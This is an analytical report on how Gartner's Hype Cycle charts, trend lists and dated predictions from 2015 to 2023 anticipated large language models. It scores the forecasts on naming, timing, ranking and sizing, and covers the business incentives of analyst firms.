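# How well industry technology forecasts anticipated the rise of large language models

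## What industry forecasts are, and what there was to foresee

An industry forecast is a published statement about the future of a technology. Analyst firms, consultancies, banks and investors make them for their customers or for the wider market. Some forecasts are charts or ranked lists of trends. Others predict the year something will happen, or estimate in billions of dollars the future size of a market that barely exists yet. Companies read them before buying software or starting a project, and journalists often quote them because the numbers are specific and the press releases are free.

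From 2015 to 2024 these firms published a great deal about artificial intelligence. During that time, large language models went from a technology known mostly to researchers to one that companies had to have a view on. The firms charge for their forecasts, so it is fair to ask how well they anticipated this change. Answering that requires some care, because "anticipated" can mean several things and most of what the forecasters wrote is not public.

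### What a large language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word piece. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules written by a programmer. During training, the system runs a stretch of text through the network, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual word more probable. It repeats this billions of times. After the words "She put the kettle on because she wanted a cup of", a good model assigns most of the probability to "tea", while a poor one spreads it over many nouns. A network that can make such predictions across millions of unrelated documents has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to follow an argument.

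A large language model writes by predicting one piece of text, adding it, and predicting again from the longer text. It can answer a question because an answer is a likely continuation of the question. The same network can translate, summarise and write computer code in the same way, without a separate program for each. Developers usually train the model further on worked examples and human ratings, so that it replies to a request instead of continuing the text as a random web page might.

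LLMs are often discussed under two broader terms. Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images, code or other content, and LLMs are its main text form. A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Gartner, the largest analyst firm, listed LLMs under this term in 2022. A forecaster writing in 2018 may have described the right technology under a name that nobody uses now, and should still get credit for it.

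### Capability, uptake and spending

A forecaster could have foreseen that large language models would become capable, that the public and firms would adopt them quickly, or that spending on them would become very large. People often treat these as one prediction, but a forecaster could easily get one right and the others wrong.

A convenient date for capability is 30 November 2022, when the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could type a request to one of its LLMs and read the reply. Research papers had shown the underlying ability growing for years, but from that day a person with no technical knowledge could check it in a minute.

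Five days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had a million users. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023. By December 2026 more than a billion people were using AI.

The effect on spending took longer to appear but became enormous. Fortune reported in October 2026, in "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...", that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but they are so high because of the AI build-out.

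Someone who followed the research closely in 2020 might have expected fluent machine writing within two or three years but thought of it as a curiosity that few would pay for. A market analyst could equally have predicted roughly the right amount of AI spending, hundreds of billions of dollars, while wrongly expecting it to go to self-driving cars and factory robots.

### Who makes the forecasts, and who pays for them

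Analyst firms are probably the forecasters least familiar to outsiders, and only a few academic researchers have studied them. *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, by Pollock and Williams, describes a $6 billion industry of several hundred firms, which grew out of a small, mainly North American group in the 1970s and which Gartner clearly leads. The $6 billion figure is about a decade old, and Gartner alone now takes in $6.5 billion a year, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, including about $5.1 billion from research, $645 million from conferences and $552 million from consulting.

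Gartner sells its research by subscription. Clients typically sign for at least twelve months, and nearly three quarters of the contracts in force at the end of 2024 ran for several years, according to Gartner's *Form 10-K* for that year, the annual report that US law requires of listed companies. "We get paid upfront," the chief financial officer told investors in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Gartner, Inc. FQ4 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026). So the firm's income depends on clients renewing, which they do if the advice feels useful this year, and whether its five-year predictions come true has very little effect on that decision.

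Much of the information comes from the same clients. Gartner counted more than 505,000 direct interactions with them in 2024. Technology vendors supply the rest in "vendor briefings", where they explain their products to an analyst. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010), a field study of Gartner, describes how one analyst prepared a ranking of software suppliers. The analyst had many contacts in organisations that used the software. At a conference, the analyst told an IT manager about a complaint from a customer elsewhere, whose project was £2 million over budget before installation had begun, and the manager argued back. Colleagues reviewed the draft before publication. A senior analyst told the researchers that an ordinary document took 42 days to publish, and that for a big or controversial one as many as 16 or 17 people would "kick it to bits".

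This is a reasonable way to find out which suppliers have unhappy customers, but it seems much less suited to spotting a technology that has no customers yet.

Analyst firms also take money from vendors, which raises a worry about bias. Gartner sells research to vendors and rents them exhibition space at its conferences. It states in *Independence and Objectivity* that the "vast majority" of its revenue comes from users of technology and that its analysts may not own shares in companies they cover. In its published answers about conflicts of interest, it adds that vendors can brief analysts whether or not they are clients and that influence over coverage has never been for sale. These are real safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much revenue comes from vendors, since the sales division that brings in more than three quarters of the contract value serves both technology users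 and vendors. In S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Gartner, Inc. FQ2 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), management put 95% of the "addressable market" with leaders inside client enterprises, but that figure counts possible customers and is little guide to actual sales. Smaller firms can depend more on vendors. Constellation, founded in 2010 by a former analyst at the rival firm Forrester, had one vendor client for every two technology buyers, its founder told The Holmes Report.

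Other forecasters make their money differently. A consultancy such as McKinsey is paid for advisory projects and mostly gives its forecasts away as advertising. This favours forecasts of large numbers, at dates near enough to justify hiring a consultant but far enough off that the client can still act in time. The forecasts draw on client work, surveys of executives, interviews with specialists and economic models. Research analysts at banks read company accounts, question management and build financial models for fund managers. The bank profits when those clients trade, and also earns fees when it helps a technology company raise money.

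Venture investors raise money from institutions such as pension funds and endowments, buy stakes in young companies, and keep a yearly fee plus a share of any profit. They hear founders' pitches and see the private accounts of the companies they invest in, so they arguably have the earliest view of any forecaster. They also have the most obvious interest in what they publish, since an optimistic essay about a technology helps those companies hire staff and attract new investors.

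These groups are connected. Venture in Security, a newsletter on the cybersecurity business, lists venture firms, banks and Wall Street analysts as the smallest group of analyst firms' customers. When several forecasts agree, it may be partly because they repeat the same original forecast.

### Why the forecasts could err in both directions

Most people expect paid forecasters to exaggerate, with good reason. Excitement helps sell advice, and vendors with money to spend buy more research and exhibition space. Gartner's management has told investors that layoffs and a pullback in venture capital hurt this part of its business. Pollock and Williams also found that people who made bold predictions faced few consequences when they were wrong. At a conference, they joined an audience of more than 200 as a Gartner analyst reviewed old slides. A 1996 slide contained a prediction that distance learning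 would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. When the analyst asked for a show of hands, few went up. The analyst then asked how many campuses offered courses that were *partly* online, got a somewhat better response, and moved on. The audience laughed at another prediction, that a new online university would have a dramatic impact on higher education, and the analyst replied that it had at least "shaken up" the sector. Pollock and Williams call such predictions "visions let loose", and contrast them with Gartner's rankings of suppliers, which analysts defend hard because suppliers can gain or lose sales over them.

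The pressures that lead forecasters to miss a technology are less obvious and, for LLMs, may matter more. Gartner states in its Form 10-K that its research agenda is "defined by clients' needs". By 2025 it was using a neural network to scan clients' searches and questions for the most urgent topics, and "analysts then write to those priorities". This works well once clients are asking about a technology. But in 2019 a chief information officer planning a budget was unlikely to ask about a research model that completed paragraphs, so an agenda based on clients' questions would have given it little space.

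Labels are another source of delay. Pollock (2012), in *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously*, argues that analyst firms can stifle novelty by naming and defining new trends. In the 2010 field study, an English council, which the researchers call Melchester, was choosing software to manage its dealings with residents, and its favourite supplier was a young company. Gartner's specialists had never heard of the company and advised against it. The supplier protested that Gartner had no category for its product. Another Gartner analyst then met the company, was impressed and told the council not to read too much into its obscurity, but the earlier advice had already given the doubters on the purchasing team the argument they needed, and the supplier was rejected. This was a single purchase long before LLMs, but it is easy to imagine an analyst in 2020 filing a general-purpose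 text model under "chatbots" or "natural language processing" and judging it by the standards of those older products.

The two kinds of pressure did not cancel out, at least before 2022. Few clients were asking about LLMs and few vendors were selling them, while other technologies, such as blockchain, had plenty of both. The commercial incentives would therefore tend to produce too much enthusiasm for those other technologies and too little attention to LLMs. After ChatGPT, the same incentives would favor LLMs. This is a guess based on how the firms earn their money, and it can be checked only against their published forecasts.

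### Four tests for a forecast

As the analyst with the old slides shows, a generous reader can find "elements of truth" in almost any prediction about technology. The same four tests, fixed in advance, therefore apply to every forecast: whether the forecaster named the technology, gave a timeframe that proved right, ranked it above rival technologies, and judged its size correctly.

Suppose that in 2019 an invented firm, Harbour Research, published this forecast: "By the end of 2023, staff at most large companies will use software that drafts text on request. This software ranks eighth among our ten technologies, behind blockchain and virtual reality. Companies will spend $3 billion on it in 2026."

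| Test | What it asks | Harbour Research |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Did the forecaster identify the technology, under any recognisable label? | Pass. The words "language model" are missing, but the description fits. |
| Dated | Did the forecaster give a time, and did it hold? | Pass, or near enough. ChatGPT arrived with thirteen months to spare. |
| Ranked | Did the forecaster put it above the technologies competing for the same money and attention? | Fail. |
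| Sized | Did the forecaster judge its scale correctly? | Fail, by a factor of ten at the very least. |

A client who followed this forecast would have known about LLMs but still invested in blockchain, so the ranking is tested separately from the naming. Naming a technology is easy for a firm that lists dozens every year, since a firm that lists enough of them will eventually name nearly everything. Where a forecaster gave no date or no size, the omission counts as neither a hit nor a wrong prediction on that test.

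A correct forecast is also weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because forecasts can help bring about what they predict. Pollock and Williams give the standard example, Moore's law, the 1960s prediction that microchips would keep growing more powerful at a steady rate. Chip makers believed it, planned around it and paid for the research that kept it true.

### What the public record leaves out

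The full reports require a subscription, so outsiders mostly see press releases, quotations in the news and reprints, all of which have been filtered. Gartner requires anyone quoting its research publicly to get approval first, normally allows only passages less than twelve months old, and forbids using them to criticise a vendor's competitor. Companies can buy the right to hand out a report, but a vendor is unlikely to pay to circulate one that makes it look bad. Commissioned studies stay inside the client's organisation. *Appendix Research Design and Methods* reports that even researchers studying analysts at first hand found that most of the work happens in private.

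"No forecast named LLMs in 2019" can therefore only mean that no *public* forecast did. A subscriber may have read a careful note on the subject that year. Judging the firms by their public forecasts may also be unfair because press releases favour striking predictions, the sort that Pollock and Williams found analysts make with the least care, while the better-defended work stays with paying clients. But the press releases are what most people see, and the firms chose what went into them.

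The other problem is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened, and no archive will fix it. This report covers LLMs because they succeeded. Anyone who looks back from 2026 for early signs of them will find plenty, but will not look for the equally promising signs of technologies that came to nothing. A forecaster who ranked LLMs low in 2018 may have made a sensible judgment given what was known that year. A fair assessment compares the forecast with the evidence publicly available at the time and with what others, including AI researchers and practised forecasters, concluded from the same evidence.

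## Gartner's Hype Cycle charts, 2015 to 2023

The Hype Cycle is probably the best-known forecast in the technology business, and it is easier to check than most because Gartner releases it every summer. Each chart is a curve on which the firm's analysts place twenty or thirty technologies as dots. Gartner publishes around a hundred charts a year, some on subjects as narrow as cloud security, and two of them matter for large language models. The Emerging Technologies chart covers all of computing, and Gartner picks its entries from 1,500 to 2,000 candidates. The Artificial Intelligence chart covers only AI and was called "Smart Machines" until 2016.

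### How the chart works

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the first Hype Cycle in 1995. The line climbs steeply, drops, then rises more gently and levels off. *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2023* (Jaffri, 2023) defines the curve's five phases. A technology enters at the Innovation Trigger, when a breakthrough, demonstration or product launch gets it into the news. Publicity carries it to the Peak of Inflated Expectations, where some projects succeed and more fail. By the Trough of Disillusionment, it has disappointed people and the press has mostly lost interest. On the Slope of Enlightenment, a wider range of companies learn what it is useful for, and on the Plateau of Productivity, ordinary buyers feel comfortable with it and adoption speeds up. Gartner's definition of the peak adds that the only enterprises making money at that point are "conference organizers and content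 publishers", a group that includes Gartner.

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) labels the vertical axis "visibility" and the horizontal axis "maturity", while more recent charts use "expectations" and "time". The paper attributes the curve's first rise mainly to media speculation and its second to better products and growing use, so the height of the curve means something different at each end.

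The horizontal axis has no calendar scale. Technologies move along the curve at different speeds, so two neighbouring dots may be two years and twelve years from the plateau. Gartner therefore uses each dot's colour or shape to show its time to plateau, the estimated number of years until mainstream adoption. The main labels are less than two years, two to five, five to ten, and more than ten. This is the only dated forecast on the chart. Jaffri's report says the plateau begins when about 20% of a technology's target audience has adopted it or is adopting it, while Linden and Fenn had earlier put the threshold at about 30%. The chart doesn't specify the target audience, so anyone checking a forecast has to guess whether Gartner meant all large companies or, say, only those that write software.

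Analysts decide each technology's position by consensus, weighing hype against maturity. For a young technology they rely mostly on hype, since they have little other evidence. The same technology can also have different positions on different charts. Linden and Fenn give the example of speech recognition, which might be further along in call centres than on desktop computers.

Linden and Fenn also sorted technologies by speed. Normal ones take five to eight years to cross the chart, "long-fuse" ones take a decade or two, and "fast-track" ones take two to four years. The signs of a fast-track technology are high value, ease of use, several strong vendors, no need for new infrastructure and a quick move from consumers to companies. In hindsight, ChatGPT comes close to fitting this description. But Linden and Fenn thought the fastest cases were hard to detect in advance, and they classed artificial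 intelligence as a long-fuse technology, a "phoenix" that keeps cycling between enthusiasm and disappointment. That was a fair summary of the field's history in 2003. They also expected fast-track technologies to arrive without much fanfare, but ChatGPT attracted wide attention in December 2022.

### Assistants and smart machines, 2015 to 2019

Gartner's Emerging Technologies chart already included several language technologies by 2015. Natural-language question answering, speech-to-speech translation and virtual personal assistants each had their own dot (Gartner, 2015), and at the time they were mostly unrelated products. One passage in the press release was a better forecast than the chart. It described the "autonomous" business, the last of six stages of digital progress, and gave as examples systems that suggest how to structure the answer to an email, write texts or answer customers'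 questions. Office workers began using LLMs for these tasks about eight years later. Gartner was right about the applications, but it did not date them or suggest that one kind of system would do all three.

Machine learning, in which programs learn from data, first appeared on the chart in 2015. It was already past the peak, according to KDnuggets' *Gartner 2015 Hype Cycle* (2015), while question answering was sliding towards the trough and might never come out. Korosec (2015), writing in Fortune, listed machine learning near the top of the chart along with cryptocurrencies, wearables and speech translation.

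Machine learning moved backwards on the 2016 chart. BigDATAwire's *‘Smart Machines’ Top the Hype Cycle, Gartner Says* (2016) reported that it was about to enter the trough in 2015 but was at the top of the peak in 2016, two to five years from the plateau. Gartner's model doesn't allow for backward movement. Machine learning probably moved back because analysts place young technologies by their hype, and the hype about it had grown.

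"Conversational user interfaces" and "general-purpose machine intelligence" joined the chart in 2016. Of all the chart's entries, the second came closest to describing a single system that could do any task. *Why the 2016 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies is all about Data* (The Digital Speaker, 2016) reported that Gartner placed it at the very start of the curve, more than ten years from the plateau, which meant after August 2026. Whether LLMs count as general-purpose machine intelligence depends on the definition, so the forecast is hard to judge, but a client who relied on it would have had no reason to prepare for a general-purpose text system in 2022.

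Gartner's 2016 chart omitted deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers and the method behind every LLM. Five months earlier, a deep-learning program from Google DeepMind had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Analytics India Magazine (2016) found the omission surprising, and BigDATAwire wondered whether Gartner preferred to invent its own names.

The omission is odder because the text around the chart was so good. Gartner (2016) predicted that "smart machine" technologies would be the most disruptive class of the next ten years, citing computing power, nearly endless data and advances in deep neural networks. Ten years on, it was right about both the class and the causes. But the firm failed to pick the right technologies within the class, and its list included smart dust (tiny wireless sensors), commercial drones and enterprise taxonomy management.

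Deep learning first appeared on the chart in 2017, when Gartner (2017) described it as "just crossing the peak". The chart is meant to give early notice of technologies, but it had left deep learning out during its entire climb. Artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, was also on the chart, still listed as more than ten years away (Hobson, 2017). The press release repeated the prediction that AI would be the most disruptive class of technologies, then added that quantum computing and blockchain were poised for the "most transformative and dramatic impacts" in five to ten years. The second claim comes from a passage on digital platforms, which may explain why it contradicts the first. Blockchain, the shared ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, had far less impact than LLMs between 2022 and 2026.

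Some readers took the many AI entries at the top of the 2017 chart as a warning. *Gartner Hype Cycle Suggests Another AI Winter Could Be Near*, an article on the voice-technology site Voicebot, described earlier "winters", when funding for AI had dried up after a boom. Despite its title, the article concluded that a pullback by business buyers was plausible but a real winter was unlikely.

Gartner (2018) predicted that AI would be virtually everywhere within ten years and available to everyone. It gave "deep neural nets" and virtual assistants two to five years, or August 2020 to August 2023. If ChatGPT counts as a virtual assistant, this is the most accurately dated forecast in the series. It probably deserves only partial credit, because the assistants Gartner's clients were buying in 2018 were scripted chatbots and voice-controlled speakers, and the release listed neural nets and assistants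 separately. The 2019 list came closer to how LLMs work by including transfer learning, the reuse of what a network has learned on one task for another.

### Generative AI comes and goes, 2020 to 2022

Generative AI first appeared in 2020. *2 Megatrends Dominate the Gartner Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2020* (Goasduff, 2020) lists it as one of five new entries on that year's AI chart, along with small data, composite AI, responsible AI and "things as customers". Small data means methods that learn from few examples, and composite AI means combining several techniques, such as neural networks and hand-written rules. Two months before the chart came out, OpenAI published GPT-3, an LLM whose abilities came from enormous amounts of text and computing power. Goasduff described generative AI, small data and composite AI as additional ways to support decisions, and did not mention text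 generation.

Gartner's 2020 Emerging Technologies chart also included generative AI, along with self-supervised learning, a training method used for LLMs in which the data supply their own answers. Self-supervised learning was gone a year later. BigDATAwire's *Gartner Shuffles the Technology Deck with Latest 'Hype Cycle' Report* (2021) counted only three of the 2020 chart's 30 technologies that returned under the same name, one of which was generative AI. Some others returned under new names. With that much turnover, clients could not follow most technologies along the curve from year to year, as the curve is supposed to allow.

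The 2021 Emerging Technologies chart put generative AI two to five years from the plateau. In its press release, Gartner (2021) listed it third among the technologies to watch, after non-fungible tokens (blockchain certificates of ownership, mostly for digital art) and quantum machine learning, and gave the example of proposing new molecules for drug discovery. Goasduff (2021) discussed that summer's AI chart in *The 4 Trends That Prevail on the Gartner Hype Cycle for AI*, describing generative AI as a source of original media content, synthetic data and models of physical objects, again with a drug as the main example. Gartner (2021) named edge AI, computer vision, decision intelligence and machine learning as the AI innovations with transformational potential.

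Goasduff also reported Gartner's expectation that by 2025 most organisations would have to shift from big data to "small and wide" data, which would reduce the amount of data AI needed. LLM developers were instead increasing their training data as fast as their budgets allowed. The forecast was partly right for buyers, since a company that rents a ready-made LLM needs little data of its own. But this is possible only because the developer has already trained the model on a great deal of data, a connection Gartner did not make.

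Gartner's two 2022 charts differ, and people sometimes confuse them. *What's New in the 2022 Gartner Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies* (Perri, 2022), published on 10 August, describes all 25 entries on the Emerging Technologies chart. They include "foundation models", with large language models as the example in the definition, but not "generative AI". Two other entries describe things LLMs can do: "generative design AI", which produces screen designs, content and code for digital products, and machine-learning code generation, which suggests code to programmers as they type. Gartner had therefore publicly identified the technology by its correct name sixteen weeks before ChatGPT's release. The chart also included the metaverse, Web3 and non-fungible tokens.

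The disappearance of "generative AI" has limited significance, because Gartner replaces most of the entries every year and most generative AI runs on foundation models. The AI chart is a fairer test because it covers only AI technologies, and it included both terms. *What's New in Artificial Intelligence from the 2022 Gartner Hype Cycle* (Wiles, 2022) presented the chart on 15 September, eleven weeks before ChatGPT. Wiles advised readers to pay particular attention to composite AI, decision intelligence (modelling how an organisation makes its decisions) and edge AI (which runs on devices such as factory cameras instead of in data centres). Wiles gave several paragraphs to composite AI and several to causal AI, which looks for causes and effects, but mentioned generative AI and foundation models only once each, in a list of six.

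Of the four tests, Gartner passed the first in 2022 and could claim a partial pass from 2020. It failed the ranking test in both 2021 and 2022, most clearly in the AI charts, where it explicitly advised clients to watch other technologies.

### The peak of 2023

Gartner's next AI chart, published on 19 July 2023, placed both generative AI and foundation models at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. Jaffri wrote that generative AI had had "an impact like no other technology in the past decade". Perri (2023), in *What’s New in Artificial Intelligence from the 2023 Gartner Hype Cycle*, relayed advice to watch generative AI and decision intelligence, which had also been recommended the year before. Architecture & Governance's *Gartner Places Generative AI on the Peak of Inflated Expectations* reported that in August Gartner also put generative AI at the peak of its Emerging Technologies chart,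 two to five years from transformational benefit. In September, *Hype Cycle for Generative AI, 2023* (Chandrasekaran and Ramos, 2023) gave generative AI its own chart.

None of this took foresight, because ChatGPT had been out for eight months. The time-to-plateau labels do not fit the report's adoption estimates. Gartner gave generative AI two to five years and foundation models five to ten, but estimated that 1% to 5% of the target audience had adopted generative AI, against 5% to 20% for foundation models. If the plateau starts at 20%, foundation models may have been close to it, yet Gartner put them at least five years away. Different analysts wrote the two entries and may have had different audiences in mind. In MarTech's *What does the future hold for genAI?*, the interviewer swapped the two labels when asking Jaffri about the estimates. Gartner (2024) shortened its estimate for foundation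 models to two to five years.

The charts don't estimate market size, so they provide little evidence for the fourth test. The closest measure is a benefit rating, which runs from low to transformational. In 2023, 12 of the 29 entries got the top rating, including generative AI, foundation models, neuromorphic computing (chips that imitate the wiring of the brain) and first-principles AI (which builds the laws of physics into models). No entry was rated below "high". With so many technologies rated transformational, a buyer couldn't use the ratings to tell which would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

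### Turning the labels into dates

A label such as "two to five years" becomes a checkable forecast once someone adds it to the publication date.

| Chart | Entry | Time to plateau | Calendar window |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Generative AI | 2 to 5 years | August 2023 to August 2026 |
| August 2021 | AI-augmented software engineering | 5 to 10 years | August 2026 to August 2031 |
| July 2023 | Generative AI | 2 to 5 years | July 2025 to July 2028 |
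| July 2023 | Foundation models | 5 to 10 years | July 2028 to July 2033 |

Gartner's 2021 chart was the last before ChatGPT to include both generative AI and AI-assisted coding. The test of each label is adoption by about 20% of the technology's target audience.

For generative AI, the answer depends on which adoption estimate is used. In a McKinsey survey of executives in April 2023, a third said their organisations regularly used generative AI in at least one business function. On that measure, the technology crossed the threshold four months before the window opened. Gartner's own estimate, three months after the survey, was 1% to 5%, presumably because it counted companies that had properly installed the technology, while McKinsey's figure included those where some marketing staff used ChatGPT. By early 2024 McKinsey's figure was 65%. The label was either accurate or slightly slow, so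 a pass on the dated test seems right. However, Gartner had illustrated generative AI with drug molecules, so a client could have had the correct date but expected the technology to matter in a different department.

Gartner clearly underestimated how soon AI would affect coding. According to Tech Newsday's *Gartner Publishes Its 2021 Emerging Tech Hype Cycle* (2021), the effects of AI on code generation were about five to ten years away. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code, had opened its LLM-based assistant Copilot to testers two months before the chart came out, and put it on general sale in June 2022. In May 2023, 44% of respondents to the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, were already using AI tools in their work. This was 21 months after the chart came out and 39 months before the start of the forecast period.

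The survey figure would exceed the threshold even if it were halved, which leaves some room for two fair objections. "AI-augmented software engineering" covers more than suggesting lines of code, and people who answer a programming site's survey are keener on new tools than most. Gartner was wrong about the order as well as the date. It expected generative AI in general to arrive years before its use in programming, but programming was one of the first jobs generative AI did well.

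A correct label deserves more credit the harder it is to get right. Gartner's four labels cover every possible future, and 24 of the 29 entries on the 2023 AI chart were labeled either "two to five years" or "five to ten years". Anyone who keeps writing "two to five years" beside a promising technology has a decent chance of being right eventually. Gartner gave generative AI that label in both 2021 and 2023, so the forecast window moved about two years later. The two windows overlap from July 2025 to August 2026, so both labels could be correct. Analytics India Magazine noted that the label for autonomous vehicles changed from five to ten years in 2015 to more than ten in 2016. By 2023 it was back at five to ten.

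### Whether technologies follow the curve

The shape of the curve is itself a forecast. Placing a technology at the peak, as Gartner did with generative AI in 2023, implies that expectations for it will fall and then recover. Several people have checked whether technologies really follow this pattern.

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture firm Icon Ventures, tracked each technology on two decades of Gartner's Emerging Technologies charts from year to year. Icon Ventures concluded that the predictions had not held up that well. Of the more than 200 technologies that appeared, only a handful moved along the whole curve roughly as expected. More than 50 appeared for a single year, and about a fifth of those that Gartner tracked for longer became obsolete before reaching the mainstream. Most of the important technologies adopted since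 2000 did not appear on the charts early.

This count depends on one investor's judgment of which technologies mattered and which had died. The single appearances are also weaker evidence than they look, because Gartner often renames technologies. The finding that important technologies arrived late or not at all best fits the LLM case, since deep learning did not appear on the chart until 2017.

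Academic researchers reached similar conclusions by different methods. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, objected that the curve joins a bell-shaped line for excitement to an S-shaped line for technical and commercial maturity, though the two have no common unit. They also compared Gartner's charts over several years and found inconsistencies. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records of technologies and again found that the records did not match the model. They suggested keeping the idea of hype, which plainly exists, and dropping the fixed sequence. All tests of this kind are limited because a position on the chart is an analyst's opinion. Comparing opinions from different years can show that Gartner was inconsistent, but showing where a technology actually was requires an outside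 measure.

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, August 2024) traced breakthrough technologies over time and found that perhaps a fifth went through the full sequence of innovation, excitement, despondency and widespread adoption. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten never recovered. If the fifth that completed the sequence were the other four in ten, only about half of the technologies fell into a trough at all. The rest came into use without one or never got that far. These figures would have given a forecaster looking at generative AI in 2023 a better starting point than Gartner's curve, which implies that a slump is coming and that recovery will follow.

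Even if a technology did follow the curve, that might not mean it had matured. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Mirage of maturity* that social dynamics alone can produce the whole pattern in people's expectations, including the recovery, whether or not the technology improves or becomes more widely used. That this can happen doesn't mean it usually does, but it undercuts the common inference that a technology has matured when talk about it revives after a slump. Such a revival is weak evidence of maturity unless someone has also measured the technology.

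### Gartner's case for the charts

Gartner's defence is that the charts help buyers with timing. Linden and Fenn presented them as a way for enterprises to decide when to adopt a technology, and warned against investing in one only because everyone is talking about it or ignoring one only because it has disappointed people. On this view, a chart shows how ready technologies are at a given time and isn't meant to predict which will be the most successful of the decade. This defence is partly fair, since a chief information officer considering whether to buy a text generator in 2019 would have done well to wait.

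The defence has become harder to maintain, partly because Gartner now offers the chart as a framework for predicting the "trajectory and impact" of technologies as well as monitoring them. Some of the errors were in timing. A software company that planned by the 2021 label for AI-assisted coding, for example, would have put off the subject until 2026 at the earliest. The second lesson is also hard to reconcile with The Economist's figures, because a buyer who stays loyal to technologies in the trough will choose a failure six times in ten.

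Gartner's written advice was sometimes better than its chart labels. In the 2023 report, Jaffri told clients to start small projects with foundation models straight away for immediate benefit, even though the label put the models five to ten years from the mainstream. Someone who saw only the chart in the news might reasonably have waited until 2028.

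## Analysts' trend lists and dated predictions, 2015 to 2022

Every October, Gartner's analysts present two lists at a conference for heads of IT. One contains about ten "strategic technology trends" for the coming year, and the other contains about ten dated predictions, most with a percentage. Forrester publishes its predictions at the same time of year, usually for only the next twelve months. Outsiders can check very few of these predictions, and almost none of those about machines and language, although a number and a deadline ought to make them easier to check than a position on the Hype Cycle.

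### Machines that write

Gartner (2015) listed ten predictions in October 2015, the first of which was: "By 2018, 20 percent of business content will be authored by machines." The candidates for automation were shareholder reports, legal documents, market reports, press releases, articles and white papers. People now use LLMs for all of these, but the prediction is less prescient than it looks because Gartner expected "automated composition engines" to do the writing.

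A composition engine of that period typically worked from a table of figures and templates written by a person. If sales were £4.0 million last quarter and £4.2 million this quarter, the engine picked the template for rising sales, calculated the change and printed "Sales rose 5% to £4.2 million". This was cheap and reliable, but the engine could write only about subjects for which someone had prepared a template and a table. Gartner correctly predicted that businesses would want machines to write their documents, but it gave no hint of a system that could learn to write from ordinary text.

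The claim became broader as others repeated it. Yseop (2017), a company that sells text-generation software, told customers that Gartner had predicted machines would generate 20% of "all content", which would include novels and text messages.

Gartner's 20% forecast for 2018 can't be checked, because Gartner gave no figure for 2015 and did not say whether it was counting documents or words. The closest later measurement covers web articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the firm Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language pages from a public web archive. Graphite found that AI had mainly written 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and that the share has stayed near half since early 2025. If business writing followed a similar path, machines passed 20% some time in 2023, about five years late. The comparison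 is loose because articles written to attract search traffic are among the easiest text to automate, unlike legal documents.

### Talking to machines

The 2015 list also predicted that by 2020 "smart agents" would facilitate 40% of mobile interactions and that a "postapp era" would begin. Gartner (2016) predicted that 30% of web browsing sessions would take place without a screen by 2020. The analysts were thinking of the voice-controlled speakers Amazon Echo and Google Home, and of people going online while they drove, cooked or exercised.

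The most widely repeated line came from the talk and does not appear in Gartner's press release. TechCentral.ie's *By 2020, you’ll talk more to machines than a spouse* printed it as a prediction for 2020: "the average person will have more conversations with bots than with their spouse". The marketing magazine CMO's *Gartner’s 10 strategic predictions for 2017….and beyond* reported that the speaker, Gartner's Daryl Plummer, had said it "somewhat tongue in cheek".

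In December 2016, Gartner (2016) predicted that virtual personal assistants such as Apple's Siri would handle 20% of all smartphone interactions by 2019. Unusually, it published some evidence with the prediction, a survey of 3,021 consumers in the US, the UK and China. In the previous three months, 42% of the American respondents and 32% of the British had used an assistant. But the survey measured how many people used assistants, not what share of their interactions the assistants handled. Someone who asks Siri for the weather every morning and then taps the phone a hundred times counts as a user, though Siri handles about 1% of that person's interactions.

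The survey figures also look wrong. Gartner reported that more than 37% of American and British respondents used an assistant at least once a day, but 37 is also the average of 42 and 32, the percentages in the two countries who had used one in the previous three months. Read literally, the figures mean that practically everyone who had used an assistant in those three months used it daily. Gartner may have mislabelled one of the figures.

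By October 2017 the preferred technology was the chatbot, which Gartner (2017) called "the face of AI". PCMA, an association for event organisers, relayed Gartner's forecast that by 2021 more than half of enterprises would spend more each year on bots than on mobile apps. Most chatbots of the time used "intent matching". A developer listed the requests customers were likely to make, such as "where is my parcel?", and gave the program sample phrasings and a scripted reply for each. If a customer asked for something that wasn't on the list, the chatbot apologised or transferred them to a human.

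Goasduff, in *Chatbots Will Appeal to Modern Workers*, expected 70% of white-collar workers to use "conversational platforms" every day by 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so the forecast would have had to come true with scripted bots and voice assistants. *How Well Did Gartner's Predictions Actually Age?*, an online tracker that scores Gartner's yearly trends, gives the 2018 chatbot trend three out of five. Its entry on *Conversational Platforms* concludes that the approach Gartner envisioned "mostly failed" and that LLMs succeeded for unrelated reasons. "Same label, different technology" is a fair verdict, and it makes three out of five seem generous.

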